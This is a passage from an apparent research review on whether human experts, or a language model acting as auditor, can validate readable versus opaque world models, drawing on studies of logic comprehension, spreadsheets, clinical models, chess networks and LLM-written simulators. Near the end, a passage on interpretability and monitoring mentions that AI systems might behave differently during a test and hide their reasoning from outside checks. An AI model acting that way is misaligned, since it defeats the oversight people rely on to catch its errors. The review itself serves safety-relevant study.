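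The two averages, 45% in the first study and 65% in the second, are not directly comparable. A participant in the first study who saw that a formula was invalid but gave the wrong reason scored nothing, but the same judgement would have been correct in the second. Random guessing also scores higher in the second study, which had two options instead of three. Measured from random guessing to a perfect score, 45% is about 18% of the way and 65% is 30%. Even this adjustment assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly, and people who lean towards "valid" don't. Hurley and colleagues also left out eight participants who gave up, and used different formulas and a different tutorial. Both studies do support the more modest conclusion that people make many mistakes when they judge short formulas about a simple game.

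### Misreadings of "until" and "if"

People can also go wrong earlier, by misunderstanding what a rule says. Linear temporal logic is a simpler relative of signal temporal logic that treats time as a sequence of steps and has operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed it.

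The four rounds of surveys covered three classes of students and a group of 29 researchers. Most questions after the first round were about a panel with three coloured lights. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of lights satisfied a formula.

Many of the errors came from ordinary words with exact technical meanings. In this logic, "the pump runs until the tank is full" also means that the tank will eventually be full. Half of the 57 students in the second round, and 9 of the 11 in the fourth, gave answers suggesting that they thought such a formula would hold even if the condition after "until" never came true. Many readers also took formulas without the word "always" as permanent rules. For example, "if the red light is on, it is on three steps later" applies only to the first step unless "always" stands in front of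 it. A reader who made this error would approve a safety rule for the tank that lacked "always" and so protected it for only one minute.

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues repeated the work with new groups, including people at a research symposium on temporal logic and beginners who had only read a textbook. The table shows the share of wrong answers in both studies. The questions differed between groups, so small differences between rows mean little.

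| Study | Group | Wrong when putting formulas into English | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| First | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| First | 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| Follow-up | 22 students, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| Follow-up | 18 students, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| Follow-up | 24 people from the symposium | 20% | 34% |
| Follow-up | 31 beginners, before a lecture | 48% | 66% |
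| Follow-up | 24 students on the same course, after it | 39% | 63% |

In every row, people read formulas better than they wrote them, which is encouraging for a plan in which a machine writes the model and a person reads it. But even specialists misdescribed about one formula in five, although the formulas described only three lights. The specialists were in a hurry because the organisers first gave them 15 minutes, though more than half finished after that.

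*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a tool that answers queries in temporal logic with video clips of an AI agent. Participants with no training in logic understood the queries and could pick suitable ones. The queries were simple, consisting of a start, an end and sometimes a constraint on what happens in between. Some participants ignored the constraint when it was the only difference between the right answer and the wrong ones.

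Older experiments used Z, a notation based on set theory and logic that software engineers use for specifications. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 people who knew Z, most of them university staff, without time pressure. One question gave a specification for a nuclear reactor, which states that if the cooler's temperature is above the maximum, the reactor's status is not "OK". Participants were told that the status is not "OK" and asked what follows about the temperature. The correct answer is that nothing follows, because the status could have changed for some other reason. The tempting wrong answer is that the cooler is too hot. In a model that Vinter and colleagues fitted to their data, an expert has about a 92% chance of answering this type of question correctly and a novice about 65%.

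That is a larger benefit from expertise than Siu and colleagues found, perhaps because each question needed one step of reasoning rather than a search through every possible path. The errors were also systematic. In an earlier pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that peer reviewers on a project team could miss such errors because they would tend to make them too.

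Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, gave 25 students on a specification course multiple-choice questions about Z, again without time pressure. The students correctly answered 89% of the questions about mathematical symbols and 79% of those about "if" statements, but only 66% when one "if" was inside another. They did worst, at 63%, on operations that leave some situations undefined, where the reader has to notice a small omission, such as a rule for adding an item that doesn't cover some cases. Students often missed these omissions even though they knew they were being tested on specifications.

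### Why readers approve too much

In the capture-the-flag study, participants were usually right about valid formulas but usually wrong about formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They also reanalysed data from Greenman's first study and saw signs of the same bias, because students had more trouble recognising when a sequence of lights broke a formula than when it satisfied one. However, Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid formulas.

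Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw up to ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true, in this case of the function's result. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was correct, assuming that the function was.

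Programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. One function, for example, returns the elements that two lists share, each listed once. The incorrect assertion for it kept duplicates from the first list, so it would have rejected a correct result. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion called it incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

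Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who missed it. Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict accuracy. English comments explaining the assertions gave no overall benefit. When the comments left out a condition, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without comments, but the programmers felt more confident. That difference in accuracy might be due to chance, though accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. If a language model explains its own world model to an auditor, an incomplete explanation could mislead the auditor in the same way.

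The way people reason may explain part of the asymmetry. In a second study, Kaufman and Murali asked ten other programmers to think aloud. The programmers did well when they could compare an assertion with the function's description clause by clause, for example by noticing that the assertion never checked whether the numbers were integers. They mostly looked for a counterexample after they suspected an error, so they had no reason to look for one when an assertion seemed right.

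The earlier estimate of how many errors readers leave in a model ignored false alarms. If a model has 1,000 statements, 20 of them wrong, a reader who performs like these programmers would reject about 10 of the wrong statements and about 256 of the 980 correct ones. Somebody would then have to sort through about 266 objections to find 10 real errors. The reader would add very little, since 98.6% of the approved statements would be correct, compared with 98% of all the statements.

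The programmers' task may have been harder than checking a world model for false statements. The researchers chose only functions for which a language model had produced both a correct and an incorrect assertion, which excluded the easiest material. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Newer models probably write fewer incorrect assertions, but the remaining errors could be easier or harder to spot.

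### Planted errors in spreadsheets

A spreadsheet is closer to a world model than a temporal-logic formula is. It explicitly models a budget or a business, with rules that calculate some quantities from others, and its readers often know the subject.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 undergraduates in information systems to find them, taking steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors on average. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, which raised the figure to 83%. In two earlier experiments by Galletta and colleagues, described in *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), individuals found 51% and 66% of the errors. The 60% assumed earlier for the tank engineer's readers is therefore realistic for people checking a short model that they know contains errors.

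The assumption that readers miss errors independently holds up less well. If three people each find 63% of the errors and miss the rest independently, together they should find 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. Panko's groups found 83%, so they missed more than three times as many errors as expected. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports a similar pattern in Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment on program code. Individuals found 23% of the planted errors, so groups of three should have found 54% if their members missed errors independently. The groups found 44%, and the best group found 63%.

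The likely reason is that some errors are hard for everyone. Groups gained most on the errors individuals found hardest, but not enough to close the gap with easier errors. Discussion seems to have added little, because the gain in Panko's groups came from pooling what the members had already found alone. A later experiment supports this. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), students corrected a spreadsheet alone, and the researchers then combined their results in every possible group of three. These hypothetical groups corrected 81% of the errors.

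Results from industry are no better. According to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), teams that inspect program code typically find 60% to 80% of the errors in a module, while one person working alone would find only 20% to 40%. Inspectors get the best results when they read no more than about 100 lines an hour. *Sarbanes-Oxley* adds that inspectors find far fewer errors in long formulas than in short ones, and estimates that even several rounds of inspection find only about 90% of errors.

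These figures support readability more than the logic experiments do. Ordinary students found most of the planted errors in one sitting, and a few readers together found four-fifths. That is very useful for checking a budget, but a single missed error could invalidate a safety proof that relies on every statement in the model.

### From specifications to world models

Most of the experiments with logic tested specifications, not world models. To judge a capture-the-flag formula, participants had to consider every path it allowed. A plant operator who reads "the valve shuts when the power fails" only has to compare one statement with one fact. Her task is easier, so the scores of 45% and 65% probably underestimate how well experts would spot false statements in a world model. The scores are a better guide to how well people foresee the combined effect of several rules. They also apply fairly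 directly to the safety specification, which people would have to audit along with the world model under Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal.

Hardly any participants were domain experts. This matters little for the grid game, because the researchers explained it fully, so ignorance of the subject can't account for many of the errors. But nobody in these studies had first-hand knowledge like that of the operator who has seen the spring on the valve. The results therefore can neither support nor refute the claim that experts would catch false facts or notice important omissions.

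Familiar subject matter can help or hurt reasoning. In the experiment by Vinter and colleagues on "if" statements, people got 90% right with realistic material, such as the reactor, and 79% right with colours and shapes. But on many tasks in their other experiments, the group with abstract material did better. The researchers also saw signs that people accepted a conclusion because they believed it rather than because it followed logically. An expert who knows how a valve works might likewise read the correct behaviour into a rule that states something else.

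In most of the studies, people had little time. Kaufman and Murali's programmers spent about two minutes on each question, while the auditors of a power-grid model might have months, along with colleagues and software. The scores are therefore a poor predictor of how well a serious audit would do. Still, extra time alone may not help much. Hurley and colleagues doubled the time and found no significant improvement, and the people who read Z made their mistakes with no time limit. The referees of Hales's proof could not finish checking it in four years.

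The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and in several of the studies about half of the items were wrong. Auditors of a good model would see errors far less often, which could make them less watchful. But higher stakes could make them more careful, and these studies don't show which effect would be stronger.

None of the temporal-logic studies included an opaque model, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for this comparison. Siu and colleagues could have given a second group a neural network that controlled the blue team, let them watch it play or test it on maps of their choice, and asked whether it would always win. People given the formulas scored 45%. The formulas would look useful if the second group had scored 35% on the same three options, but if it had scored 60%, people would have been better off without them.

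## Experiments comparing transparent models with opaque ones

The best-known argument for reading a model comes from a hospital project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. The project's aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Researchers trained several kinds of model on patient records, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.)

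A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients.

Caruana later recalled, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), that the team asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

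The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned that asthma lowers risk, because the networks had trained on the same kind of records. Nobody found the pattern in the networks directly. The researchers knew how to repair it, such as by retraining without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need repair. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one number.

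Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at, and the version tested also included ten terms for pairs of inputs. This readable model had an AUC of 0.857, higher than both random forests, an opaque method (0.846), and logistic regression (0.843).

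The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which the earlier project had missed. Caruana believes the old neural network had learned the chest pain pattern too, but the rule-based system had no rule about it. So a readable model trained alongside an opaque one can reveal an error in the opaque model, but it may not reveal others.

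The heart rate curve revealed a fault in the records. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Apparently the records listed every normal rate as zero. A hospital that entered a real rate of 80 would have received a prediction based on no data, and a history check on the same records could not have revealed this.

The asthma case shows that reading a model can expose a dangerous error that checking it against past records would miss, since the rule was true of those records. It gives no detection rate, because nobody planted errors or counted those the doctors missed, and people retell the story because the reading succeeded. It also doesn't show that reading was necessary. The pneumonia dataset had only 46 inputs, many of them yes-or-no. Someone could have changed asthma from "no" to "yes" in the existing patient records and seen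 the network's predicted risk fall. A short program could have repeated this test for every input.

Larger models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers looked only at the six that most raised the risk for each of three patients. They accept that experts can't carefully examine every term in such a model, and suggest sorting the terms by importance. This helps catch common errors, but a term that matters to only a few patients could end up far down the list.

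### Editing a readable model

GAM Changer lets doctors correct additive models by adjusting their curves on a screen. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how a physician on the research team used it on a model trained on data from 26,564 patients to predict which children need treatment for sepsis.

The model's risk curve had a peak at a body temperature of 96°F (35.6°C). The physician knew of no reason why a child at 96°F would be in more danger than one at 95°F, and replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down before they treat for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

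Another odd result turned out to be reasonable. The predicted risk was lowest for patients who took about five breaths a minute fewer than the normal rate for their age. The textbook range for adults, for example, is 12 to 20 breaths a minute, but healthy adults actually take 12 to 15. A reader without medical knowledge might have mistaken this result for an error and changed it. But an expert can find a plausible explanation for almost any curve. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumped at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggested retirement and changes in health insurance as possible reasons, though they acknowledged that the jump might be an artefact.

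GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, but accuracy on past records is a poor guide to whether such an edit is right. Correcting the asthma term, for example, would make the pneumonia model fit its records worse. The edit therefore depends on the expert's judgement, so Wang and colleagues added safeguards. The tool shows which groups of patients an edit affects, records each edit and the reason for it, and makes the user confirm every change before saving. An earlier paper on the tool, *GAM Changer* (2021), calls for more research on how to audit and regulate model editing.

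### One model, shown and hidden

To isolate the effect of readability, an experiment has to show people the same model in readable and opaque forms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online.

Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price. Some participants also saw the model's formula, while others used the model as a black box. The shorter version of the formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two facts or all eight.

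People who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict, by about 0.9 standard deviations as calculated from the published test statistics. But they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box did, although nearly everyone would have done better on ordinary flats by accepting its predictions.

The researchers then showed participants a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The table gives the results for this flat, with effect sizes again calculated from the test statistics.

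| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected less, by 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Corrected less, by 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not have to guess the model's prediction | Corrected less, by 0.4 |
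| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The formula may have overloaded people with numbers, so they missed the odd layout. People may also have stuck close to their own earlier guess, since in the first two experiments they had to guess the model's prediction before estimating the price. Those who saw the formula correctly guessed a high number, while the others assumed the model's prediction would reflect the layout and guessed too low. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody made such a guess, and the success of the warning fits the first reason.

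These participants were pricing flats, not looking for faults in the model. The researchers did look for faults, and they found this one by reading the formula. They noticed its large figure for bathrooms and designed the flat to exploit it, and they remark that this would have been harder with a black box. The study therefore contains evidence that a formula helps people who are checking a model but distracts people who are using it. The help with checking matters more for validation, but the evidence for it is the experience of a few researchers who had built the model, while the evidence for the distraction comes from thousands of participants.

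A smaller experiment did ask people to locate a model's errors. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained an additive model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it made mistakes such as predicting higher demand in strong wind. They told 42 participants that the model was imperfect, showed them its curves, and let them practise on 16 cases with feedback. Participants then picked the range in which the model was most wrong from six options. They were right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The study took them 74 minutes on average. Their results were not significantly different with help from a chatbot than with written guidance.

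The participants' own predictions were still better than the model's, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with 121. Everyone saw the curves, so the improvement could have come from the feedback or common sense about cycling rather than the curves. Kruschel and colleagues plan to add a group with a black-box model.

### Audits that use only queries

In the flat-price experiments, participants who saw a black-box model could not query it. An audit that allows queries tests such a model more fairly. Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, carry out audits of this kind in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*.

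They used 25 facts about each patient in a large stroke trial to train eight models, which predicted either death or "death or dependency" six months later. The models were of four kinds, two of them readable and two opaque. From each model they made three flawed copies with one planted error each:

- In one copy, the model underestimated the risk for a particular group, such as women with a certain loss of vision.
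- In another, a known risk factor had the opposite effect, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the risk.
- In the last, the risk jumped or dropped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, without being told which ones had flaws. It could write short programs that ran the model on invented patients and returned its predictions, but it could not see the model's contents. A typical audit took 16 minutes and used 12 programs.

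It found the planted error in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 successes in 24 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The error it missed was the weakest of the reversed risk factors.

The table groups the results by kind of model. The last column gives the share of the variation in a model's predictions that Astra's written description reproduced.

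| Kind of model | Form | Planted errors found | Problems reported per audit | Accuracy of the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Readable | 5 of 6 | 1.5 | 99.5% |
| Additive model | Readable | 6 of 6 | 22.5 | 99.0% |
| Boosted trees | Opaque | 6 of 6 | 19.0 | 97.7% |
| Neural network | Opaque | 6 of 6 | 4.1 | 94.1% |

Astra described the neural networks a little less accurately, but it found every error planted in them. It detected seven out of eight reversed risk factors, which are the same type of error as the asthma rule. A query audit might therefore have found the asthma pattern in the 1990s neural network, if the pattern's effect was large enough.

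Astra also reported many problems that weren't serious or didn't exist. Liu and Yang checked its reports against the model's average behaviour, using a rule they had set in advance. Of the 1,089 reports they could check, 60% failed. Most of these described something real but smaller than the rule's threshold, but 15% of the checkable reports described features that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. When Astra found the planted error, it nearly always listed it first. However, it also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted error, so a problem at the top of the list was not enough to conclude that a model was flawed. A program can filter out many of the bad reports by sending further queries, which requires no patient data.

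Liu and Yang wrote a script to find the 24 planted errors, and it found all of them. They knew what kinds of error to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge, but its prompt listed the same three kinds of problem. This is the study's most important limitation as evidence against readability, because the main advantage claimed for reading a model is that the reader doesn't have to think of the right questions, and here the prompt already contained them. The planted errors were also large, with most changing the odds of death by a factor of about 2.7.

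The study also tested the models' contents against what happened to patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight clean models, and only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. An auditor can describe a model accurately and still know little about whether it is right. The same is true of someone who reads an explicit model.

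### What access to the weights adds

Liu and Yang also let Astra see the weights of two neural networks. Its descriptions of the networks were 95.1% accurate, compared with 94.7% when it could only query them. Neither network had a planted error, so the comparison does not show whether seeing the weights helps to find one.

In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding in the brain and planted a known relationship in some of them, such as a risk that starts to rise when a laboratory value passes 6. When Astra had the weights in its prompt and no tools, it recovered the relationship every time in networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six attempts in networks with 3,457. It could not do the necessary arithmetic, so it described how the network behaved near one typical patient and generalized that to all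 patients.

With a calculation tool, Astra succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, including 12 attempts in which it could only send queries and could not see the weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 audits of networks without a planted relationship. Astra had been limited by its ability to calculate, and a readable format would not remove that limit in a large model.

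One of these networks contained an error that, much like the asthma rule, came from the records. Liu and Yang simulated a region where families take dying relatives home, so the hospital fails to record many deaths among women farmers over 65. A network trained on these records underestimated that group's risk, and it would have passed a history check on the same records. Astra found the group in all six audits that used the calculation tool, including three conducted by queries alone, because the network predicted a far lower risk for the group than its members' other characteristics implied.

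Astra was much worse at repairing the network. When Liu and Yang asked it to raise this group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged, it raised every patient's by 0.8, which kept the largest error for any patient as small as possible. With the calculation tool and a stated tolerance, it raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 but also changed other patients' by 0.2 on average. A physician with GAM Changer can edit one curve without altering the others. On this evidence, readability may help more with correcting an error than with finding it.

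The two studies by Liu and Yang show that queries can work well on opaque models with 11 to 25 inputs. Neither study compared querying with reading an explicit model, for example by having Astra read the coefficients of a logistic regression or the curves of an additive model. Astra might have found as many errors that way, with fewer false alarms.

### Testing an opaque world model from outside

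Unlike a clinical model that makes one prediction per patient, a world model has to track a situation as it changes. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether networks could do this for chess. They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, to continue games written as lists of moves, without giving them the rules. To make only legal moves, the networks would have to track where the pieces are, at least implicitly.

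Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if it always answers a legal sequence of moves with another legal move. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. To look for failures, the researchers wrote an adversary that plays white. At each turn, it picks the legal move that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

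None of the networks was sound. One trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when white played the moves the network rated most likely, 67% when white moved at random, and 97% against the adversary. The adversary forced a network trained on 16 million human games into an illegal move in fewer than 40% of games, but in 86% when the games began with 60 random legal moves, which led to unfamiliar positions. The network had apparently seemed more robust in the first test because it kept games close to those in its training data.

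The tests required no understanding of the networks, and they found failures that the average had hidden. However, checking the answers required the rules of chess, which are an explicit world model. Nobody has such a complete set of rules for an epidemic or a city's traffic, but partial rules can still catch some errors. If the tank network predicts 1,200 litres in a 1,000-litre tank, an engineer can reject the prediction without a full model of the tank. An explicit model could therefore help validate an opaque one even if it were too crude to replace it.

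The adversary could also see the probability of every possible reply, which is more information than a query audit usually provides. An auditor who sees only the chosen move would have less to guide the search.

### How far people can read neural networks

The difference between readable and opaque models would matter less if researchers could translate a network into statements that people understand. In the chess study, Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to work out the position of the pieces from a network's internal activity. For the networks trained on the largest datasets, they examined illegal moves that an adversary had provoked by trying to confuse the probe. Only 2% to 19% of those moves would have been legal on the board that the probe reported, so the probe usually had enough of the position right to rule out the move the network made. Further tests suggested that the probe and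 the move prediction relied on largely separate parts of the activity. Someone who used the probe to read the board would therefore have learned little about the network's next move. However, earlier researchers who studied networks trained on the board game Othello had argued that such board states do influence the moves.

Another approach is to summarise how a model uses each input, with standard software for explaining predictions. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested these summaries by trying to rebuild the model's predictions from them. They found that some widely used quality measures give a deliberately damaged summary a better score than an intact one, so a good score doesn't guarantee an accurate summary.

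Work on large language models has produced better tools for interpreting them, but not a full translation of their computation into human-readable terms. One such tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report as a preliminary result that an improved version more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

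Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into components that people can interpret. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explained that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

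These tools are useful for investigating what a system was doing when it misbehaved. But validating a world model requires knowing what it would predict in situations that haven't occurred yet, and a readout of its activity in one situation doesn't show that. For now, a developer who chooses an opaque world model has to rely mostly on testing it from outside.

Lindsey also warns that outside tests, which look only at outputs and written reasoning, may miss more problems as language models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This matters most for AI systems that act and might behave differently during a test, and less for fixed predictors like the stroke models, which always give the same answer to the same input.

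### Predicting and planning

Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting deaths should keep the rule, because asthmatics who receive the usual care are less likely to die. A hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it, because its decision changes the care patients receive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die when they go straight to intensive care and 25% would die at home, while the average for all patients is 11%. A model that predicts 5% for asthmatics would pass any test against past records, because nearly all the asthmatics in them received intensive care. If a hospital treats the 5% as the risk of sending an asthmatic home, it underestimates that risk by a factor of five. A model used for planning must predict what would happen after an action that the records may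 not contain.

The pneumonia models could not be used to answer that question because they had no input for the treatment a patient received. This omission was as easy to see in the neural network's list of inputs as in the readable model's. The readable model helped because the omission produced a rule that looked wrong, which prompted people to ask why. An omission that produced a plausible rule would probably have escaped notice.

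Caruana and colleagues warn that their additive models describe correlations, and that readers will be tempted to interpret them causally. A causal diagram of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues want would include an arrow from asthma to intensive care and another from intensive care to survival. The experiments with pneumonia patients, flats, bicycles and strokes all used predictive models, so they give only indirect evidence about how well experts would check such a diagram.

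Planning also makes rare errors more likely to matter. A planner searches for actions with good predicted results, and a result can look good only because the model is wrong. The chess adversary did something similar on purpose, and the failure rate rose from 17% to 97%. Random trials can therefore greatly underestimate how often a planner will encounter a model's errors, so testers also need to try the inputs that the planner would choose.

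A readable model can have the same problem. An ordinary controller might never keep pumping into a full tank, but a planner told to store as much water as possible would do so at once, because the tank rules never subtract the spilled water.

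## Tests of readable world models written by language models

A language model can turn a page of description into a working program in minutes, so an engineer no longer has to write a readable world model like the tank rules by hand. Someone still has to check whether the program describes the tank correctly.

The engineer first describes the tank in ordinary language. The language model then writes a program that takes the tank's current state (such as 600 litres) and an action (such as "start the pump") and returns the next state. Software checks that the program runs, accepts every allowed action and never returns an impossible state, such as a negative volume. If the program passes, a planner uses it to compare possible actions. Either the engineer's description or the model's translation of it into code may be wrong, and automatic checks do little to catch a wrong description.

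*Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) automates the process for systems such as banks and transport networks, where the state changes at distinct events. A language model first plans the components and the messages that pass between them, then writes each component separately. Test scripts check the simulator's log for breaches of the description, such as an effect that comes before its cause. One score measures how often a simulator runs and writes a proper log, and another measures how well the log follows the description. With GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, the method scored 90% for running and 87% for following the description. With a Llama 4 model from Meta, it scored 100% for running and 31% for following the description.

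### Exact programs from exact rules

The best results for world models written as code come from Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. They wrote three small worlds by hand: a software team with a backlog and bugs, an orchard that several agents share, and a hospital queue. A language model small enough to run on a laptop wrote a program for each world from its rules in English. In 24 runs of 20 steps, the programs gave exactly the right state at every step. When the same language model predicted each next state directly from the rules, it made at least one error in every run.

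The programs were also good for planning. In the software world, a planner gained points for shipped work and lost them for bugs. It scored 7.5 when it used the program to look three steps ahead, the same as with the true rules. A simple rule of thumb scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. A planner that used the language model's direct predictions scored 0, but it looked only two steps ahead and may have wasted moves on replies that the software could not parse.

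One comparison model shows that passing a history check proves little. It found the most similar of 10,000 recorded cases and copied what had happened next. It reproduced all eight ordinary runs exactly, but got only 30% right on questions chosen to cover every branch of the rules.

Schwoebel and colleagues could measure all this because they had an exact environment to check against. They also gave the language model that environment's own rules, so they were testing whether it could translate correct rules into a correct program. Nobody has the true rules of a real software team. When the language model had to infer the rules from recorded steps, its program answered only 43% of the questions correctly, and larger language models did no better. In a related experiment, random actions never produced the data needed to identify two of five hidden rules, because those rules had an effect only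 in states that random actions rarely reached.

The automatic checks accepted any program that ran and stayed within a few declared limits, so a program could pass and still be wrong. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, though each had at least one wrong branch. Accuracy also fell as the number of interacting rules grew. The laptop model's programs answered every test question correctly with four rules, 53% with eight, and 15% with sixteen. Stronger models can certainly handle more rules, but the programs were exact only in worlds small enough for a person to check by hand.

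### Programs that run but differ from the reference

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a world model that passes mechanical checks also describes its situation faithfully. Five language models each wrote three world models of each of nine simple games, 135 in total. Each world model had to list the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probability of every next state and what each player observes. Of the 135, 134 passed a strict audit, which checked, among other things, that probabilities added up to one and that the program could reach every state.

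Djaffal and colleagues had also written a reference model of each game. Their comparison first matches up players, states and actions, so that different names don't count as differences, and then follows both models for three moves from the start. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces. Precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference also contains. The score combines them:

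score = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

Suppose the reference has 10 units of structure and the generated model has 30, of which 8 match. Coverage is 80%, precision is 27%, and the score is 0.4. A model can therefore include most of the right content and still score badly because it adds a lot that isn't in the reference.

Only 28 of the 134 models matched their reference exactly. The mean score was 0.366, or about 0.2 without the exact matches. One of the worst was a model of a bidding game written by Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model. The reference has two levels of bid, and the task explicitly ruled out inventing others. Claude's model had four levels and 101 states, and it scored 0.04. A planner using it would choose among strategies that don't exist in the game. An automatic checklist of what each model should contain and avoid passed all 135 models, including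 this one.

Two reasonable models of the same system can differ, so the mean of 0.366 does not imply that the models were 63% wrong. A model of a game may have a single final state called "finished" or a separate one for each result. A model of the tank may track litres or only "low", "normal" and "full", and either could be good enough to prevent an overflow. Chen and colleagues also note that one description can allow several valid simulators, so they check logs against rules instead of comparing programs. In the study by Djaffal and colleagues, the most common difference was in the number of final states. The language models also tended to do badly on the same games, which the researchers take as a sign that those games allow several reasonable models.

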